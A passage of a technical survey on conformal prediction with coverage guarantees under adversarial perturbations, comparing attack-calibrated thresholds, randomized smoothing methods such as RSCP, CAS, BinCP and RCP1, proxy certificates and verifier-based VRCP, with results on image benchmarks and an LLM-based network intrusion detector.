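| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

The first two rows match the theory. For small budgets, the test attack lowers the true label's probability and the calibration attack lowers the cut-off, each in proportion to its strength, so coverage depends mainly on the difference between the two strengths. Qian and Xing prove that raising the calibration strength shifts the range of test strengths that keep coverage within a chosen band, without changing the length of that range. In the experiments, the network trained at 4/255 and calibrated at 8/255 kept coverage between 88% and 92% for test budgets from 6/255 to 11/255. Calibrating at 16/255 moved this range to between 14/255 and 20/255. Coverage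 therefore stays within the band if the defender misjudges the attacker's budget slightly, but not if the attacker uses twice the expected budget.

The last two rows don't fit the theory. Coverage rose with the strength of the attack, and it fell to about 70% when the attacker used only a quarter of the expected budget. A likely reason is that FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so a network trained on large FGSM perturbations can learn to infer the label from the perturbation itself, which is harder when the perturbation is weaker. The tiny prediction sets in these rows probably have the same cause. If so, a PGD attack would give very different results.

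Calibrating against a stronger attack than expected is therefore not always safer. For the network trained at 12/255 and tested at 10/255, raising the calibration budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered coverage from 91.2% to 88.8%. Qian and Xing nevertheless say in the abstract of the 2026 conference version that coverage varies monotonically with calibration strength. Their tables support this for networks with little or no adversarial training, but not in general.

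They also report that adversarial training shrinks the sets. On CIFAR-100, with calibration and testing both at 8/255, the mean set size fell from 70.5 labels after clean training to 17.1 after training at 4/255 and 4.9 after training at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels, it fell from 160 to 137 after training at 4/255 but rose to 178 after training at 8/255. Their theoretical argument assumes that the wrong labels share the remaining probability symmetrically, but an attack often concentrates it on one of them.

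### Protection against most perturbations

Ghosh, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction*, replace the expected attack with random noise. They ask for 90% coverage when the perturbation is a random draw, independent of the input, from within the budget. Their method takes a quantile of quantiles. With a nominal level of 90% and one possible setting of its free parameter, it works like this:

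1. Add many random perturbations to each calibration example, and compute the true label's score for each.
2. For every example, find the value that 94.7% of its scores don't exceed.
3. Set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values over the calibration set.

About 95% of new examples then have a value at or below the threshold, and each of these keeps its true label in the set for at least 94.7% of perturbations. Multiplying the two gives 90% coverage. The theorem assumes exact quantiles, but Ghosh and colleagues show that the error from estimating them shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples.

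One random perturbation per calibration example would already guarantee 90% coverage on average, by the argument for matched perturbations. The second quantile adds some control over how the failures are distributed across examples, because 95% of examples must each stay covered under most of the noise.

The tests used ℓ2 budgets of 0.125 on the two CIFAR datasets and 0.25 on ImageNet. Against random noise, the method's sets were about 20 labels smaller on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than those of Gendler and colleagues' method, which aims for coverage against every perturbation within the budget. With APS, Gendler and colleagues' sets averaged 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and 60 on ImageNet.

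The improvement comes from a much weaker guarantee. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. To first order, a random perturbation therefore typically changes the score by only about 1/55 (one over the square root of 3,072) as much as one of the same length along the gradient. The perturbations an attacker wants are so rare among random ones that they can all fall within the few per cent that the method may ignore. A second theorem lets the noise at test time differ somewhat from the noise used in calibration, but the noise must still be independent of the input. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an attacker, who computes the perturbation from the input.

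Ghosh and colleagues tested a variant under PGD, on networks trained with added noise. Coverage stayed within two percentage points of 90%, and the sets were again smaller than with Gendler and colleagues' method, by more than 10 labels on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. This is encouraging evidence, but only about one attack, which the probabilistic theorem doesn't cover.

### Calibrating against a list of attacks

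Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, prepare for several attacks at once, including FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries alone. They train networks against specific attacks, compute a threshold from calibration images under each attack, and use the highest threshold.

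Luo and colleagues then treat the choice of network as a zero-sum game. The attacker picks an attack that makes the prediction sets large, while the defender picks a network, or a random mixture of networks, that keeps them small. On three datasets of small medical images, they found that empirical coverage stayed high and that the best defence was often to use a single robust network every time, which did better than mixing the networks equally.

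Taking the highest threshold guarantees coverage against any single attack on the list, because raising a threshold can't remove a label, but not against an attacker who picks a different attack for each image. Suppose FGSM pushes the true label out of the set for one tenth of images and PGD does so for a different tenth. Coverage is 90% under either attack, but an attacker who uses whichever one works brings it down to 80%. The defender can prevent this by running every attack on each calibration image and keeping the highest score, though this raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

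Whether a list can ever be enough is a matter of dispute. Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, think it is the right thing to defend against. They assume that the attacker knows the classifier completely but uses only known attacks, and they recalibrate the threshold for those attacks. They also object to worst-case guarantees on several grounds:

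- Finding the best perturbation within a budget is NP-hard in general, so exact verification quickly becomes too expensive for large networks.
- Real attacks are heuristics that reach only some of the perturbations within the budget. A guarantee that covers the rest makes the sets larger in order to stop attacks that nobody can carry out.
- Some of the resulting security claims are unfalsifiable, since no one can produce the attacks in question.
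- Certification in other fields tests products against specific, identified threats. When someone discovers a new attack, the defender can add it to the list and recalibrate.

The argument from computation is strong, and anyone who has to deploy a large network this year may have no alternative. The argument from unreachable perturbations is weaker, because what attackers can reach depends on which algorithms people have invented so far. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, for example, looked robust on MNIST until Sitawarin and Wagner found a better attack. NP-hardness doesn't protect the defender much either, because an attacker can succeed with any perturbation that pushes the true label's score above the threshold, even if it isn't the best one.

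The charge of unfalsifiability also seems partly misplaced. In principle, one successful attack would refute the claim that no attack within a budget brings coverage below 90%, although nobody can test whether the extra labels were necessary. Adding new attacks to the list and recalibrating restores coverage only after somebody has noticed the attack, which in a deployed system may be long after it began.

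Carlevaro and colleagues also compared networks of varying robustness from the public collection RobustBench and found that the more robust ones returned smaller sets of labels. A defender who accepts a set of labels instead of a single label still benefits from adversarial training, as in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

### An intrusion detector and four attackers

Li tested calibration on attacked inputs using network traffic, where the attacker can't change part of the input. The classifiers are mainly large language models fine-tuned to read a text description of a network flow (the packets exchanged in one connection) and choose among five labels. The attacker controls features such as the number of packets and bytes sent. A perturbation shifts these features at random within a set limit, and the code then recomputes totals and rates so the description stays consistent.

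Each of three runs used 300 flows for calibration and 300 for testing, with a nominal coverage level of 95%. The table gives coverage for a model based on LLaMA3-8B at the smaller of two budgets. The middle column shows weighted conformal prediction, an existing remedy for distribution shift. It keeps the clean calibration set but gives more weight to examples that resemble the test inputs.

| Dataset | Clean-calibrated | Weighted | Attack-calibrated |
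|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

Weighting works badly when almost no clean flows resemble perturbed ones, because a few calibration examples then get almost all the weight. At the larger budget on RT-IoT2022, coverage was 16%, 73% and 64% in the three runs.

Calibrating on attacked inputs restored average coverage on all three datasets, but the sets stayed close to one label only on HIKARI-2021. On CIC-IDS-2018 they averaged 4.21 labels out of five. A method that ignored the input, returning all five labels 95% of the time and none otherwise, would reach 95% coverage with an average of 4.75. The perturbation had damaged the model's ranking of the labels so badly that the top four included the true one for only 92.2% of flows, and changing the threshold does not change the ranking. Coverage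 also remained low for some rare kinds of network attack, falling to 48% for one class. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the lowest class coverage on HIKARI-2021 from 48% to 98%.

These perturbations were random. A second attacker drew 20 random perturbations for each flow and kept the one that most reduced the confidence of a substitute model, built with the decision-tree method XGBoost. This changed between 66% and 72% of the correct predictions on CIC-IDS-2018, yet coverage stayed close to 95%. This coverage is less impressive than it sounds, because a set with four of the five labels will usually still contain the correct label when the top prediction changes.

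The third attacker could query the language model itself and kept whichever of the 20 perturbations gave the true label the worst score. Coverage on CIC-IDS-2018 fell to about 87.5% for the LLaMA3-8B model and to between 76.0% and 78.8% for one based on Qwen3-8B, up to 19 points below the nominal level. Attack calibration still helped a great deal, since the Qwen model's coverage at the smaller budget was 28.6% with a threshold calibrated on clean inputs.

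The attack tries only 20 random guesses, without using gradients or improving on earlier guesses, so a better search would reduce coverage further. Li warns that an attacker who knew the threshold might do more damage, but this knowledge wouldn't help with the same 20 guesses, because taking the highest score is already the best choice. The defender could run the 20-guess search on the calibration flows, whose labels are known. This would restore the guarantee against that search, but not against one with 200 guesses.

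Li's solution is to score only features that the attacker can't change. An attack therefore can't change the prediction set or its coverage. This holds even against an attacker who knows the model, the threshold and the true label, and it requires no assumption about how the attacker chooses a perturbation.

Removing only the controlled features isn't enough, because others depend on them. Packet rate, for instance, changes with packet count. Li therefore applied eight random perturbations to each flow in a sample and removed every feature that changed. On RT-IoT2022, this left five features: the flow's duration, the number of return packets, their total payload, the count of one kind of flag in them, and the initial window size announced by the other machine.

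Models with the full set of features had 99.4% to 99.6% accuracy on clean traffic, but their coverage fell to 0.6% or less under the 20-guess query attack. With the five remaining features, accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower, between 85.7% and 92.2%, and the attack had no effect. In all 180 attempts Li counts (three fine-tuned models, three runs each, 20 rounds per run), the text given to the model was byte-for-byte identical to the clean version.

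That result mostly confirms that the software works as intended. Li chose the five features because the perturbation code had not changed them, and the attack used the same code. A version that removed only the directly controlled features kept 94.2% accuracy, more than any of the strict models, and lost 0.5 to 1 point of coverage. A better search might do more damage through the features this version retained.

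The guarantee depends on whether real attackers are as limited as the code assumes. An attacker can lengthen a flow by pausing between packets, and Li's general description of what attackers can influence includes durations. An attacker can also change the number and size of the packets coming back by sending a request that prompts a longer reply. If any of the five features can be changed in these ways, the classifier needs a bound on how much its scores can change as a result.

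## How does adding random noise give a coverage guarantee against every small perturbation?

Knowing a limit on how far an attack can raise a label's score is enough to restore the coverage guarantee, even against attacks not yet invented. This limit is usually unknown for an ordinary deep network, but a defender can create one for any network by adding random noise to the input before classifying it.

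### Raising the threshold

Suppose no perturbation within the budget can raise any label's score by more than M. The defender calibrates on clean examples as usual, which gives a threshold q, and then puts into the set every label whose score is at or below q + M. Gendler and colleagues proved that these sets have robust coverage, meaning coverage at or above the nominal level for every perturbation within the budget. The proof is short:

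1. Let S be the true label's score on the clean test input. By the ordinary conformal theorem, S ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Let S′ be the true label's score after the attack. The attack can add at most M, so S′ ≤ S + M.
3. Whenever S ≤ q, it follows that S′ ≤ q + M, so the set contains the true label. This happens with probability at least 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network, the calibration set, the threshold and the true label, because step 2 holds however they choose the perturbation. A threshold calibrated on attacked examples is valid only against the attack procedure that the defender ran. The guarantee still requires exchangeability, but only for the clean version of the test input, which has to come from the same source as the calibration examples.

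The theorem is useful only if M is small. HPS and APS scores lie between 0 and 1, so M = 1 is always a correct bound, but raising the threshold by 1 puts every label in the prediction set.

### Averaging the score over noise

Gendler and colleagues' method for getting a small M is randomly smoothed conformal prediction, or RSCP. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel value of each copy, and averages the scores of the copies. The smoothed score is

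s̃(x, y) = Φ⁻¹(average of s(x + v, y) over the noise v)

where each value in v has standard deviation σ, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Any base score s between 0 and 1 will do, including HPS and APS. The calibration images get the same treatment, so the smoothed scores are exchangeable.

In RSCP, the defender adds random noise to each image it receives, after the attacker has chosen a perturbation. In Ghosh and colleagues' probabilistic method, random perturbations represented the attack, and the theorem didn't cover deliberate attacks.

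The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, with standard deviation σ in every direction. An attack with ℓ2 budget δ moves the centre of this cloud by at most δ. With δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the centre moves by at most half a standard deviation, so the clean and attacked clouds mostly overlap. The network's average scores over the two clouds therefore can't differ by much, even though it may give very different scores to two neighbouring images.

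The average scores of the clean and attacked clouds differ most when the score is 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack and 0 on the other. Suppose 60% of the clean cloud lies on the side that scores 1. In a normal distribution, this puts the boundary 0.253 standard deviations from the centre. An attack that shifts the cloud half a standard deviation further into that side increases the distance to 0.753, so 77.4% of the copies now score 1. Whatever the original average, Φ⁻¹ converts it to a distance in standard deviations, and the attack can increase that distance by at most δ/σ. Therefore M = δ/σ for every image and every label.

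In this example M is 0.5, and a threshold of 0.60 on the average HPS score becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.60) + 0.5) = 0.774.

The average probability a label needs to enter the set falls from 0.40 to 0.226. If the averages are 0.45 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.25 for fox, the set grows from {cat} to all three labels. Because the averages add up to 1, the largest possible set grows from two labels to four.

### Coverage and set sizes

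Smoothing helps even without the raised threshold. At a nominal level of 90%, it lifted Gendler and colleagues' HPS coverage under attack from below 40% to 86.78% on CIFAR-10, 87.10% on CIFAR-100 and 88.12% on ImageNet. Yan and colleagues later ran the full method on the same kinds of network, with attacks designed for smoothed classifiers:

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Coverage, HPS | Mean set size, HPS | Coverage, APS | Mean set size, APS |
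|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 93.54% | 2.11 | 95.68% | 2.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 93.43% | 14.30 | 93.53% | 16.19 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 94.12% | 16.64 | 95.36% | 51.72 |

Coverage is several points above the nominal level because the threshold allows for the worst possible score function, and real networks are less sensitive to perturbations than that function. The attack may also have missed the most damaging perturbation. Ghosh and colleagues got larger APS sets from the same method, so set size presumably also depends on the network and settings.

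The prediction sets are larger even when no one attacks. Gendler and colleagues found that sets for clean images were about as large as those for attacked ones, with coverage above the nominal level. They suggest running a detector first and raising the threshold only for images it flags. The guarantee would then depend on the detector, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown that an informed attacker can easily evade one.

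More noise makes M smaller but also makes the images harder to recognise. On CIFAR-100 with δ = 0.125, the sets were smallest when σ was about twice δ, and the same ratio worked well on the other two datasets. The network also has to be trained on noisy images. When Gendler and colleagues tried the method on a CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean images, coverage was still valid, but the sets averaged 9 labels out of 10.

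These experiments use far smaller budgets than the work on attack-calibrated thresholds, where the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR images. Keeping σ at twice that length would mean adding noise with a standard deviation of 3.5 to pixel values between 0 and 1. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images had already fallen to 48% at σ = 1.

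Set sizes also grow quickly at budgets much smaller than 1.74. On CIFAR-10, with σ kept at twice the budget, Yan and colleagues measured mean HPS set sizes of 2.11 labels at a budget of 0.125, 3.30 at 0.25 and 5.76 at 0.5.

### The gap between the theorem and the program

The bound M = δ/σ applies to the exact average over all possible noise, but a program can only estimate that average. Gendler and colleagues used 256 noisy copies per image for the two CIFAR datasets and 64 for ImageNet, and noted that they had no bound on the estimation error. Yan and colleagues pointed out that without such a bound, the robustness guarantee doesn't hold for the method as people run it, even though measured coverage had been fine.

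Adding an error bound is difficult because the threshold depends on every calibration image. If each of 10,000 estimates is within its error bound with probability 0.999, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 10,000 are within their bounds is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

Yan and colleagues' corrected method, RSCP+, avoids this problem by treating the estimate itself as the score. Conformal prediction allows random scores (APS has its random u), provided calibration and test examples get them in the same way. The threshold τ then needs no correction, and only the test image's score does. The argument goes from the clean image's estimate to its exact average, then to the attacked image's exact average, and finally to the attacked image's estimate. The step between the two exact averages uses δ/σ. The other two use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that an average of N independent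 values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expectation by more than

b = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

with probability at most β, and likewise for falling short of it. A label enters the set if its estimated average score is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ + b) + δ/σ) + b.

Each use of the inequality can fail with probability β, so the defender calibrates at a nominal level of 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α.

The correction can make prediction sets much larger. With N = 256 and β = 0.001, as in Yan and colleagues' tests, b is 0.116. The threshold of 0.60 that RSCP raised to 0.774 now rises to 0.974, so a label with an average probability of 0.026 is included. If τ is above about 0.64, every label is included. The thresholds in the tests were evidently above this, because RSCP+ on its own returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

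### Two ways to shrink the sets

Raising a threshold does little harm if few scores lie just above it. Yan and colleagues' first remedy, post-training transformation, changes the base score so that fewer scores fall there. It replaces each score by its rank among the scores of 500 held-out images, expressed as a share between 0 and 1, and then applies a steep sigmoid centred on 0.9. A rank of 0.895 becomes 0.12 and a rank of 0.905 becomes 0.88, so nearly all scores end up close to 0 or 1. The transformation never reverses the order of two scores, so it doesn't affect ordinary conformal prediction, but it does change the averages over noise.

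The other remedy, robust conformal training, retrains the last layer of the network. Each training batch goes through a smooth approximation of the whole procedure, including the noise and the raised threshold, and the loss penalises large sets. On CIFAR-10, retraining took about 95 minutes on two graphics cards. The table gives mean set sizes with HPS and 256 noisy copies, at the same budgets as before.

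| Dataset | RSCP+ alone | With transformation | With transformation and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 26.06 | 18.30 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.12 | not tested |

The ImageNet average of 59.12 labels also depended on a sharper error bound, the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives a narrower margin when the noisy copies have similar scores. With Hoeffding's inequality, the transformed HPS sets still contained all 1,000 labels. Even the 59.12 average is a poor guide to individual runs. The standard deviation over 50 random splits was 136, as expected if one split returned all 1,000 labels and the others averaged about 40.

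Using more noisy copies shrinks the sets further:

| Noisy copies | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.29 | 26.06 | 59.12 |
| 512 | 2.09 | 13.60 | 19.68 |
| 1,024 | 1.95 | 12.43 | 10.34 |

With 1,024 copies and the transformation, the corrected ImageNet sets are smaller than the 16.64 labels of the original RSCP, whose guarantee had the gap. Most of the reduction comes from the transformation, which cut the uncorrected sets to 8.52 labels. But running the network a thousand times per image is a lot for any system that has to answer quickly.

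### Using the whole distribution of scores

RSCP keeps only the average of the noisy scores, so it has to allow for the worst function with that average, whose scores are all 0 or 1. Real scores are often much less extreme. Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced a method in 2024 called CDF-aware sets, or CAS, that uses this information. (The CDF, or cumulative distribution function, gives the share of scores at or below each value.)

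Suppose half the noisy copies of an image give the true label a score of 0.5 and the other half give it 0.7. The average is 0.60, so with δ/σ = 0.5 the bound used by RSCP is again 0.774. But no copy scored above 0.7, so the worst an attack can do is turn some of the 0.5s into 0.7s. The share of 0.5s can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.50) − 0.5) = 30.9%, so the average after the attack is at most 0.309 × 0.5 + 0.691 × 0.7 = 0.638.

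In general, CAS divides the range of scores at points b₁ < b₂ < … < bₘ and finds the share pⱼ of noisy scores at or below each point. The average under attack is then at most

bₘ − Σ Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − δ/σ) · (bⱼ₊₁ − bⱼ)

where the sum runs from j = 2 to m − 1.

The size of the correction now differs from image to image, so there is no single M to add to the threshold. The defender can instead correct the scores before calibrating. For each calibration image, they replace the true label's score with its worst value under attack, and take the usual quantile of these worst values as the threshold. They compare a new image's smoothed score with this threshold without correcting it. The coverage guarantee holds because the worst value for the clean test image is exchangeable with those for the calibration images, and the attacked score can't exceed it.

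Calibrating this way also takes less computation, because it needs one bound per calibration image, for the true label only, while correcting test images needs one for every label of every image. With 204 calibration images and 100 test images from CIFAR-10, calculating the bounds took 0.94 seconds instead of 3.08. The difference grows with more labels or more test images. These times exclude running the network on the noisy copies, which takes the most computation. CAS used 10,000 copies per image.

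Without a correction for estimation error, CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP on every dataset and at every budget tested. At larger budgets on ImageNet, the RSCP sets were two to three times as large as the CAS sets. With the correction, RSCP soon returned nearly all ten CIFAR-10 labels as the budget grew, while CAS did not.

A related experiment measured set sizes under poisoning, in which the attacker perturbs the calibration images instead of the test images. If the attacker may perturb every calibration image, the CAS threshold without the correction for estimation error is the same as the one that protects against evasion. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.12, the sets averaged 2.47 labels without the correction and 3.17 with it. At 0.25, they averaged 4.48 and 7.32, respectively.

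The corrected sets at 0.25 contained the true label for 99.6% of images, against a target of 90%, so the bounds were still very loose. At 0.12, the sets were no smaller than the 2.69 labels that Yan and colleagues got at a nearly identical budget, using transformed APS scores and only 256 noisy copies. The comparison is rough because the calibration sets were very different in size and the correction for poisoning differs slightly from the one for evasion. But it suggests that a better choice of score can also provide much of the advantage of CAS over RSCP.

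### One certificate for every image

Yan and colleagues' transformation turned most scores into something close to 0 or 1. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski went all the way in 2025 with binarized conformal prediction, or BinCP, which asks only whether each noisy score is below a cut-off. In terms of scores that are low for a good fit, it works as follows:

1. Fix a share p. In most of the tests it was 60%.
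2. For each calibration image, find the lowest value that at least a share p of the true label's noisy scores don't exceed.
3. Set the cut-off t at the usual conformal quantile of these values. For about 90% of clean images, at least 60% of the noisy copies then give the true label a score of at most t.
4. Calculate how far an attack can reduce that share. With Gaussian noise, the answer is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ).
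5. For a new image, put into the set every label for which at least this reduced share of noisy copies scores t or less.

With p = 60% and δ/σ = 0.5, the reduced share is 40.3%, so a label enters the set if about two in five noisy copies support it, instead of the three in five needed without an attacker. The calculation in step 4 is the certificate, a proved bound on how far the attack can change the result. It doesn't depend on the image, the label or the network, so the defender does it once. CAS needs at least one for every calibration image.

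Steps 2 and 3 resemble Ghosh and colleagues' quantile of quantiles, but step 4 allows for the worst perturbation within the budget.

BinCP still has to estimate shares from a finite number of copies, but a share is easier to estimate than a whole distribution. Each copy gives a yes or a no, so the number of yeses follows a binomial distribution, for which exact confidence intervals exist. On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies were enough for small sets, while the CAS sets grew significantly with fewer than 2,000.

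The difference is greatest on ImageNet. The methods must allow for estimation error on every calibration image and for each of the 1,000 labels, so each estimate needs a very high confidence level. With 2,000 copies and a nominal level of 90%, CAS returned all 1,000 labels. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski had to lower the nominal level to 85% to get a meaningful comparison, and BinCP gave smaller sets there too. It also gave smaller sets than CAS on CIFAR-10 at each budget they plotted, and smaller sets than RSCP+. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.02, its sets were half the size of those from Jeary and colleagues' method, which uses network verification instead of noise.

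BinCP works with other kinds of noise and other norms. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values, a special uniform noise has so few relevant outcomes that a program can go through all of them, so the shares are exact and need no correction for estimation error. On CIFAR-10, the uniform noise gave much smaller sets than Gaussian noise for the same ℓ1 budgets.

### A single noisy copy

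The methods so far need many copies because each of them estimates some property of an image's noisy scores. Zargarbashi and colleagues showed in 2025 that a defender can skip this step. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the test image, and otherwise runs ordinary conformal prediction at a higher nominal level. To guarantee coverage of 1 − α under attack, the defender calibrates at

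1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + δ/σ).

For a guarantee of 90% with δ/σ = 0.5, this is 96.3%.

The proof applies the noise bound to coverage itself instead of to scores. Take a particular calibration set, with its noise, and a particular clean test image. Over fresh draws of the test noise, the set contains the true label with some probability c. An attack within the budget can reduce this probability to no less than

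g(c) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − δ/σ).

Conformal prediction guarantees that c is at least 96.3% on average, but it doesn't determine how c varies between images. Because g is convex (its graph curves upwards), the average of g(c) is at least g of the average c. Since g(96.3%) is 90%, coverage under attack is at least 90%.

Because g is convex, the bound under attack is lowest for a given average c when all images have the same c. If every image had c = 96.3%, the bound would be 90%. If instead 96.3% of images had c = 1 and the rest had c = 0, the bound would stay at 96.3%, because g leaves 0 and 1 unchanged.

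By the same argument, a classifier that adds one draw of noise but leaves the nominal level at 90% has coverage of at least g(90%), or 78.3%, under any attack with δ/σ = 0.5. A defender who calibrated at 96.3% would also have at least 78.3% coverage against an attacker with twice the expected budget.

RCP1 doesn't estimate an average, so it needs no correction for estimation error. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that its sets are about the same size as those BinCP produces with 70 to 110 noisy copies of each image. They don't claim that it beats methods that can use unlimited copies. But RCP1 runs the network only once per image, which makes a much larger network practical. On ImageNet, a large vision transformer with RCP1 gave smaller sets than the smaller network did.

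Large perturbation budgets require large calibration sets. The nominal level rises to 98.9% at δ/σ = 1 and to 99.95% at δ/σ = 2. With fewer than about 1,900 calibration images, the threshold at 99.95% would be infinite and every prediction set would contain all the labels.

RCP1's guarantee is also weaker than those of RSCP+ and BinCP in one respect. Those methods ensure that if the clean image's set contains the true label, so will the attacked image's set, apart from a small allowance for estimation error. RCP1 guarantees coverage only on average over the noise, and Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that an attacker can break the guarantee if the noise is fixed. Drawing fresh noise for each submission prevents this but makes the output random. Suppose an attacked image's set contains the true label with probability 90%. If the attacker can submit the image ten times and choose any result,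 the chance that at least one set omits the true label is about 65%.

### Cheaper certificates for single labels

Classifiers that return one label can also trade computation for certainty. Their usual certificate also relies on noise: the classifier labels many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. If a share p of the copies gets that label, a perturbation of size δ can't reduce the share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. While this bound is above one half, no other label can become the most common. Otherwise, the classifier abstains. A typical certificate takes 2,000 runs of the network, 50 to pick the label and 1,950 to estimate p.

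Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of this work with a cheap test, which they call a proxy certificate. The proxy runs the network on one noisy copy and approves the label if its probability is above a cut-off λ. A false approval occurs when an attack has changed the label and the proxy approves it anyway. To keep false approvals below, say, 5% of all inputs, the defender sets λ like this:

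1. Run the full certificate on a few hundred calibration images, which don't need labels, and note which ones it fails to certify. Only these can lead to false approvals, because an attack within the budget can't change the label of a certified image.
2. Add noise once to each calibration image and record the network's probability for its label.
3. Choose the lowest λ for which the share of images that are both uncertified and approved is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − δ/σ), with a small finite-sample correction.

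With δ = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the permitted share in step 3 is 2.7%. By the reasoning behind RCP1, an attack can raise this share to at most 5% on average. The table compares the shares of ImageNet images that the full certificate and the proxy approved, and gives the proxy's measured rate of false approvals.

| Network | ℓ2 budget | Full certificate | Proxy | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
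| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.29% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% |
| Vision transformer | 0.25 | 79.0% | 58.6% | 1.83% |
| Vision transformer | 0.50 | 68.4% | 37.5% | 0.31% |

The proxy takes 50 runs of the network to pick a label and one more to approve it, about 39 times fewer runs than the full certificate. At small perturbation budgets it approves most of the images that the full certificate does, but at 0.50 it approves only a little over half as many. A defender can recover the rest by running the full certificate on every image that the proxy rejects, which takes 829 runs per image on average at a budget of 0.14.

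Using more computation for calibration also helps. With 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image, the proxy approved 49.8% of images for the vision transformer at a budget of 0.50, up from 37.5%. The defender has to calibrate this way only once, and the computation per new image stayed the same.

Zargarbashi and colleagues don't construct prediction sets in this work, so there are no set sizes to compare. The approved share corresponds to an abstaining classifier's answer rate.

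The 5% limit on false approvals is a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. If the proxy approves 29% of images and 5% of all images are false approvals, about one approval in six is wrong. The guarantee would allow this, though the measured rates were much lower. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't control which clean images arrive. An attacker who can submit their own images could choose only from the classes on which the proxy makes most of its mistakes, where the rate of false approvals may be well above 5%.

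## Can network verification or bounded sensitivity give the same guarantee more cheaply?

Smoothing limits how far an attack can move a score, but it usually requires running the network on many noisy copies of each image. A defender who has the network's weights can avoid the noise, either by calculating limits on the network's outputs or by training a network whose design fixes the limit in advance. The resulting prediction sets aren't random and need no correction for estimation error.

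### Bounding the outputs with a verifier

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a budget, and returns a lower and an upper bound on each output over every perturbation within the budget. The simplest kind passes intervals through the network layer by layer. Suppose an attacker can set pixel a anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and pixel b from 0.1 to 0.3. One neuron computes a + b, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and another computes a − b, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If a third neuron subtracts the second result from the first, subtracting the intervals gives a range of 0 to 0.8. But the true result is 2b, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The bounds are correct but twice as wide as necessary, and this slack tends to build up over many layers.

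CROWN, a widely used verifier, passes linear functions of the input through the network instead of plain intervals. It would get this example exactly right, but it still has to approximate the non-linear parts of a network. Other verifiers find exact answers but need a lot of computation. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that exact verification is NP-complete for ordinary networks built with ReLU, the most common non-linear function.

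Jeary and colleagues combined verifiers with conformal prediction in a method called verifiably robust conformal prediction, or VRCP. It has two versions. VRCP-I uses the verifier at test time ("I" stands for inference):

1. Calibrate on clean examples as usual, which gives a threshold q.
2. For each label, find an upper bound on the probability it could have anywhere within the budget around the received image. One minus this bound is the label's best-case score.
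3. Put into the set every label whose best-case score is at or below q.

The proof adds one step to the ordinary one. If the attacked image is within the budget of the clean image, then the clean image is also within the budget of the attacked one. The true label's best-case score around the attacked image therefore can't exceed its score on the clean image, which is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

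For example, with a threshold of 0.60, an attacked cat photograph with probabilities of 0.35 for cat, 0.55 for dog and 0.10 for fox gets the ordinary set {dog}. If the verifier's upper bounds on these probabilities are 0.48, 0.66 and 0.15, the best-case scores are 0.52, 0.34 and 0.85, and the set becomes {cat, dog}.

VRCP-C uses the verifier during calibration instead. For each calibration image, it finds a lower bound on the true label's probability over all perturbations within the budget, which gives a worst-case score. The threshold is the usual quantile of these worst-case scores, and new images get their ordinary scores. Coverage is at least 1 − α by the same argument as for CAS, the smoothing method that replaces calibration scores with their worst values under attack.

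Both proofs hold for any distance between inputs that is the same in both directions and that the verifier can handle. VRCP therefore works with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, while the δ/σ limit from Gaussian smoothing is for ℓ2. Jeary and colleagues tested ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but report no ℓ1 experiment.

VRCP-I has to run the verifier on every new image, but the defender can change the budget from one image to the next. VRCP-C does all the verification beforehand, but the defender has to recalibrate it for a new budget.

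### VRCP's set sizes and run times

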